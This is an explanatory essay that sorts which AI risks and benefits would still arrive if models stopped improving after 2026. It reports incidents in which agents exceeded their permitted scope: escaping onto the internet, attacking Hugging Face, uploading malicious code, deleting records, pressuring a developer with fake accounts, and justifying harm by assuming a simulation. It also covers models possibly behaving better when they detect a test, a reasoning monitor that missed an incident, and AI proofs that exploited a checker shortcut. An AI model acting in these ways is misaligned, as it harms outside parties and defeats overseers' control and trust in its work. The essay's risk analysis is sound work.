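Ordinary software has already caused a failure like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI agents can also fail together because copies of a model tend to make the same bad decision. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, agents got onto the internet and set up an unauthorised message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which took part in an attack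 on Hugging Face's live systems.

If only the best models stopped improving, other companies would catch up and organisations would have more suppliers to choose from. This would protect them if one supplier had an outage or went bankrupt, but would help less if the models shared a weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Reliance would also deepen with time. A hospital whose AI fails in the first year can go back to its old procedures, but after ten years few of the staff may remember them.

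### Would a plateau weaken the largest AI companies?

GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the market for the most capable models until 2030. Much of the gain would then go to those companies, their investors and whoever controls key inputs such as chips. Models somewhat behind the best would become commodities that many companies offer.

If the best models stopped improving, they would become commodities too. For example, if the leading model saves a customer $10 on a task and the next best saves $7, the leading model's developer can charge up to $3 more than its rival. When the rival's model catches up, the developer loses that $3 and has to compete on price or service. Open-weight models are about four to seven months behind, so this advantage could shrink within a year.

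Other advantages would last longer. The largest companies own data centres, and they can build AI into the email and office software that firms already use. A firm that has spent two years connecting one supplier's agents to its records may not want to start again for a small saving. A financial crash could also bankrupt smaller suppliers.

How far rivals could catch up would depend heavily on the kind of plateau. If the leading companies withheld their best models, rivals would catch up only with the public ones. A law against training larger models could also protect the leaders if it stopped weaker companies from matching the models the leaders already had.

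### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Power could also move away from people in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work instead, the government has less reason to do so.

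The table breaks the argument into steps and marks which of them could happen with the models of December 2026.

| Step | Does it need better models? |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences | No, this describes the present |
| AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of those roles | Yes, though today's models can already take over many tasks |
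| Competition pushes firms and governments to use AI even if they would rather not | No |
| Institutions that need people less take less account of them | No, but the effect is only as large as the substitution |
| Loss of influence in one area weakens people in others, for example when companies use AI profits to lobby for favourable laws | No |
| People can no longer reverse the change | Probably yes, because it requires institutions to manage almost without them |

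If models stay at today's level, the argument applies to some groups of workers more than to humanity as a whole. American dockers won payments for accepting containers because they could still stop the ports. Translators whose clients can use AI have much less to bargain with. But most income would still go to workers. Even in Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, which assumes better models than today's, workers get more than half of national income in 2030. A state that gets most of its taxes from wages would still depend on people working.

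Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the second step even for much more capable AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI, by specifying what it should do and checking that it has done it. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably reply that firms lose out to competitors if they keep people who only slow the process down. A plateau strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since firms have more reason to pay people to check AI's work if the models stay unreliable.

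Influence also depends less on being needed than you'd expect from the argument. Retired people do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote. But their governments still depend on other people's work, so their example doesn't show that votes would be enough to preserve people's influence if almost nobody worked.

### Chatbots as company

Kulveit and colleagues also apply their argument to culture, because people who spend their time with AI have less influence on one another. Some people already use chatbots for company, and it can help in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in experiments that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.

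The effects of heavy use look worse. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day. Participants were randomly assigned to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't control how long people used it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

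Walker and colleagues found that apps designed to support students' well-being improved some outcomes, such as resilience and social connection, but had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or stress. They found little evidence about the emotional effects of using ordinary chatbots for schoolwork.

GO-Science lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability. People already enjoy talking to chatbots, and companies could make the chatbots more engaging during a plateau by adding better voices and longer memories of each user. If competitors' models became equally capable, keeping users attached would be one of the few ways left for a company to stand out.

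## Which dangers and benefits need more capable models?

Wider use of today's models could be enough to make people lose skills or become dependent on chatbots. Forecasts of an AI takeover or 10% annual economic growth usually assume much better models. We can sort such predictions by supposing that models stay at their December 2026 level while their use grows for twenty years, then asking whether the effect would still occur in full, be smaller than if progress continued, or not occur.

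An effect is *diffusion-driven* if it would still occur without better models, because wider use of existing ones is enough to cause it. It is *capability-dependent* if it needs better models, and *mixed* if it would occur without them but be smaller. Deep use of AI would take about twenty years in the slow case above. The test includes models that companies keep private. It also includes anything models can do only at great expense, because prices can keep falling during a plateau.

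The test needs a specific prediction, such as "today's models will halve the time it takes to develop a drug". Two people could disagree for years about a vaguer one, such as "today's models will transform medicine".

### Could today's models escape human control?

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI that can undermine control, tends to do so, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The AI would have to hide from oversight, carry out long plans and defeat people's countermeasures in the real world over a long period.

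In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI was well short of this. Agents lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Part of that judgement became outdated that summer, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over several days. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN, concludes in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions were present in that incident. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't take the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

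People stopped those agents. A takeover would require AI to keep winning for months against governments, companies and other AI systems that were trying to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that today's models have a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible loss of control in the first year. If that chance stayed the same each year, the total over twenty years would be about 2%. If defenders used the plateau to halve it each year, the total would be about 0.2%. Better models could instead raise the yearly chance, so the risk of a takeover depends mainly on models becoming more capable.

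Giving today's models more access could still raise the risk. A model that can't seize a power grid from outside might do great damage if the operator had put it in charge. Among GO-Science's scenarios, only Take-Off, which has the most capable AI, includes AI systems with concealed goals and significant control over critical systems. But operators also lose control of some systems in Open Frontier, one of the slow-progress scenarios.

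### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Researchers have long worried that future AI systems would ignore limits and mislead the people supervising them. Weaker versions of this behaviour have already affected real companies. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

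In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to register, and tried to find money for a phone number it could use to get an address. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

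Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it detected that it was on the real internet. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same test.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the record of the incident to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then rerunning the model. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly behaved the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic found no attempts to hide actions, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond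 the assigned task.

In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of these runs the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records found only six such runs. The comparison is rough, because that search covered many models and most of the tests were probably isolated from the internet as intended. But isolation seems to have prevented far more incidents than the models' own restraint did.

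Such incidents might become more common even if the models stayed the same. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and its released models have safeguards that were switched off for the tests. But as AI spreads, firms will probably use AI agents more often to test their own security, and those agents will be told to attack. People can also run open-weight models without safeguards.

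Developers could reduce the danger without making models more capable. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by attacking something outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But before doing harm, the newer models always correctly wrote that the exercise was simulated, so the test can't show how they would behave in a real system. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

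Monitoring has a similar weakness. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the same behaviour reliably. Even if developers used a plateau to fix such gaps, more agents with more access would tend to cause more incidents, so this danger is now driven by wider use.

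### AI that rapidly improves itself

AI already does part of the research that produces better AI. Whether this feedback becomes rapid depends on how much each gain speeds up the next. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to AI's current capability, *A*, raised to the power *p*. If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially and each doubling takes equally long. If *p* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first then takes 12 months, the next two take 6 and 3, so in theory capability becomes infinite after 24 months.

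No real process grows like that for long. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and other obstacles to flatten the curve well before then, though nobody knows at what level. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and AI can do a lot of research without setting off a rapid feedback loop.

A plateau by definition rules out a loop in which AI models speed up their own improvement, but it might make a later loop start faster. If the cost of running a fixed model fell fourfold a year, the same money would buy about 1,000 times as much AI research labour after five years. Anyone who then found a better way to build AI could use all of that labour to develop it. GO-Science warns that slow progress could make institutions more likely to be surprised by a sudden breakthrough.

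### Help with biological weapons

Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that one model from that year outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. That test measured knowledge, but making a weapon also requires equipment, controlled materials and practical work, which some experts think remain serious barriers for novices.

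Earlier studies found that AI gave little or no practical help, but a later one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially more with related tasks than internet access alone. Some of these studies were small, and models have since improved. Legal limits on the research and secrecy about the results make it hard to judge how large the risk is.

If the best models stopped improving, AI's information about biological weapons would still reach more people, because open-weight models would catch up and users could remove their safeguards. The physical difficulty of making a weapon would remain and would limit the added danger. Governments could use the plateau to extend checks on orders for synthetic DNA, improve disease surveillance and develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. These defences would also help against natural outbreaks. But a software update can't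 make people immune, so slow preparation would do more harm than it would with hacking.

### Rapid growth and household robots

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they expect AI's abilities to increase very rapidly. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would roughly double output in 15 years.

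In their account, double-digit growth needs fast automation across the whole economy and AI that automates research. People must also keep spending heavily on what AI produces, firms must find buyers and invest, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much. A plateau would make the first two much less likely.

The gap is also large. Twenty years of 10% annual growth would make an economy 6.7 times as big. In the calculation above, using AI for half of all tasks, with today's saving on each, would raise output by about 12% in total.

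Epoch AI reaches a different conclusion with a model in which growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. McKinsey thinks existing technology could in theory automate more than half of working hours, so if both were right, explosive growth might not need better AI. That depends on what counts as automation. If AI does a task without people, a firm can produce more just by adding chips, but if people must check the work, the supply of people still limits output. Today's models mostly need that checking, so growth above 10% probably requires more capable models, while a modest rise in output would come from wider use of current ones.

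General household robots would also need better AI. In GO-Science's slow-progress scenarios, robots in 2030 do repetitive, precise tasks in controlled places such as factories. Even where GO-Science assumes progress continues at its current pace, robots adapt to people and changing conditions but are not widespread outside industry. Homes are harder than factories because every kitchen is different and people move things around. Genewein and colleagues leave robotics out of their forecasts, which therefore offer little evidence about when this might change. Factory robots could still spread during a plateau, and cheaper parts would help, but higher sales alone wouldn't make a robot able to handle an unfamiliar kitchen.

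### What science could still gain

Existing models can do a large part of routine theoretical research in some fields, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. They spent months building tools to direct AI research closely, but got few results. Then they gave agents a topic, a folder of papers and computing tools, supplied no scientific ideas, and told them to keep going. The agents started producing results within a day. Their notes, drafts and formal proofs covered five areas of optimisation and physical science, and Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

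Models remain less reliable on other scientific work. Terminal-Bench Science contains 70 tasks from real research, including analysing data and running simulations. GPT-6 Astra completes 65% of them, compared with 10% for Claude Opus 4.8. If models stopped improving, the best one would still be unable to complete about a third of the tasks.

Researchers could still find many new uses for a fixed model. In a project that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, AI worked through 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proposed answers to 212. Of the 200 answers that people graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, though most were rediscoveries. That is roughly one meaningful answer for every 54 problems. At that rate, the same model would produce about 1,300 meaningful answers to 70,000 open questions.

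The supply of easy questions would shrink, because a second attempt at the same 700 problems would probably find much less. Cheaper computing would offset some of this by allowing longer attempts. By an outside estimate, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, would have cost a customer up to $10 million. If such costs fell fourfold a year, a run of that size would cost about $10 after ten years. New results would also raise new questions.

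Science could also gain from checking old work. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Scientists could apply the same method to decades of papers during a plateau. They would still have to decide which concerns were justified, so the gain would depend on their time and the price of computing.

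Even a formal proof needs some human attention. In one set of 71 AI-written proofs, 34 used a shortcut hidden in a definition to pass a proof checker without proving the intended result. A person can often catch this by reading the definitions and the final statement, which takes much less time than checking the whole proof.

Medicine would benefit more slowly because new drugs and vaccines have to work in people. The journalist Olivia Le Poidevin reports that the UN's panel found that AI is already speeding up their development. But Bengio and colleagues note that proteins designed by AI often don't work as intended, so researchers must test them in laboratories.

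Faster drug development depends only partly on more capable models. Suppose finding a drug takes five years, and trials and approval take another eight. If existing models cut the search to two years, the drug arrives after ten years instead of thirteen. A search that began in 2027 would produce a medicine in 2037, so many of the medical benefits of today's models would arrive in the second half of a twenty-year plateau. Better models might save more by predicting which drugs would fail in people before anyone paid for a trial.

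A plateau would rule out the largest gains people hope AI will bring to science. Of GO-Science's scenarios, only Take-Off has AI compressing decades of scientific breakthroughs into years. Gusev and Bernal Neira think most of their argument would still hold under a plateau, including the need to reform peer review, but not their forecast that agents will move far ahead of people.

### Does catastrophic risk depend on future models?

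Many of the people most worried about AI think the worst risks will come mainly from models that don't exist yet. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* warned in September that companies racing to make their AI more powerful were increasing the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic wants developers to coordinate the pace of progress, partly so that safety research can catch up. If they are right, a plateau would remove much of the danger, at least while it lasted.

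GO-Science warns that cyberattacks, the misuse of scientific abilities and AI operating outside human control could all cause significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". But even its slowest scenarios assume better models than today's, so they aren't evidence that a plateau now would be equally dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a "normal" technology, think institutions can manage both present and future AI, because people can limit what systems are allowed to do and improve safeguards as they learn. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, points out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity learned to manage high risks through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Lu doubts that these methods will be enough as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. There would be less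 reason for that doubt if agents stopped improving.

The people who fear future models have the stronger case on takeover and rapid self-improvement, because a takeover requires AI to keep beating people who are trying to stop it, and rapid self-improvement requires AI to keep getting better. Biological weapons are the most important exception, because today's models may already provide the necessary help and one success could kill a great many people. For most other harms, GO-Science's warning also applies to today's models, though the damage would usually be smaller and easier to recover from.

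### Sorting the effects

Some effects that required more capable models in 2023 now require only wider use. When Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath test of research-level mathematics in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a later set of problems. If models had stopped improving at the end of 2023, they could not have proved important open conjectures, however much people used them. Current models can, and more use will produce more proofs.

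Agents that break into real systems on their own are another danger that once needed more capable models and no longer does. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Models at the 2023 level could only do software tasks that take a human minutes, so they couldn't have kept such an attack going, however many people used them.

The table applies the test to 15 effects, counting from December 2026.

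| Effect | After twenty years with models fixed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover against human resistance | Very unlikely to arrive | Capability-dependent |
| Rapid self-improvement | Doesn't arrive while the plateau lasts | Capability-dependent |
| Help with biological weapons | More people get information, but physical barriers remain | Mixed |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Arrives, and grows with access | Diffusion-driven (capability-dependent in 2023) |
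| Fraud and fake sexual images | Arrives | Diffusion-driven |
| Hacking | Arrives, then may ease as defenders fix flaws | Mixed |
| Loss of skills through reliance on AI | Arrives where people stop practising | Diffusion-driven |
| Gradual disempowerment | Some groups of workers lose influence | Mixed |
| Growth above 10% a year | Very unlikely to arrive | Capability-dependent |
| Output a few per cent higher | Arrives | Diffusion-driven |
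| General household robots | Unlikely to arrive | Capability-dependent |
| New medicines | Arrive, but fewer and often after 2036 | Mixed |
| Proofs of open mathematical problems | Arrive, but the easier problems run out | Diffusion-driven (capability-dependent in 2023) |
| Checking published research for errors | Arrives, as fast as people can review the results | Diffusion-driven |
| Decades of science in a few years | Doesn't arrive | Capability-dependent |
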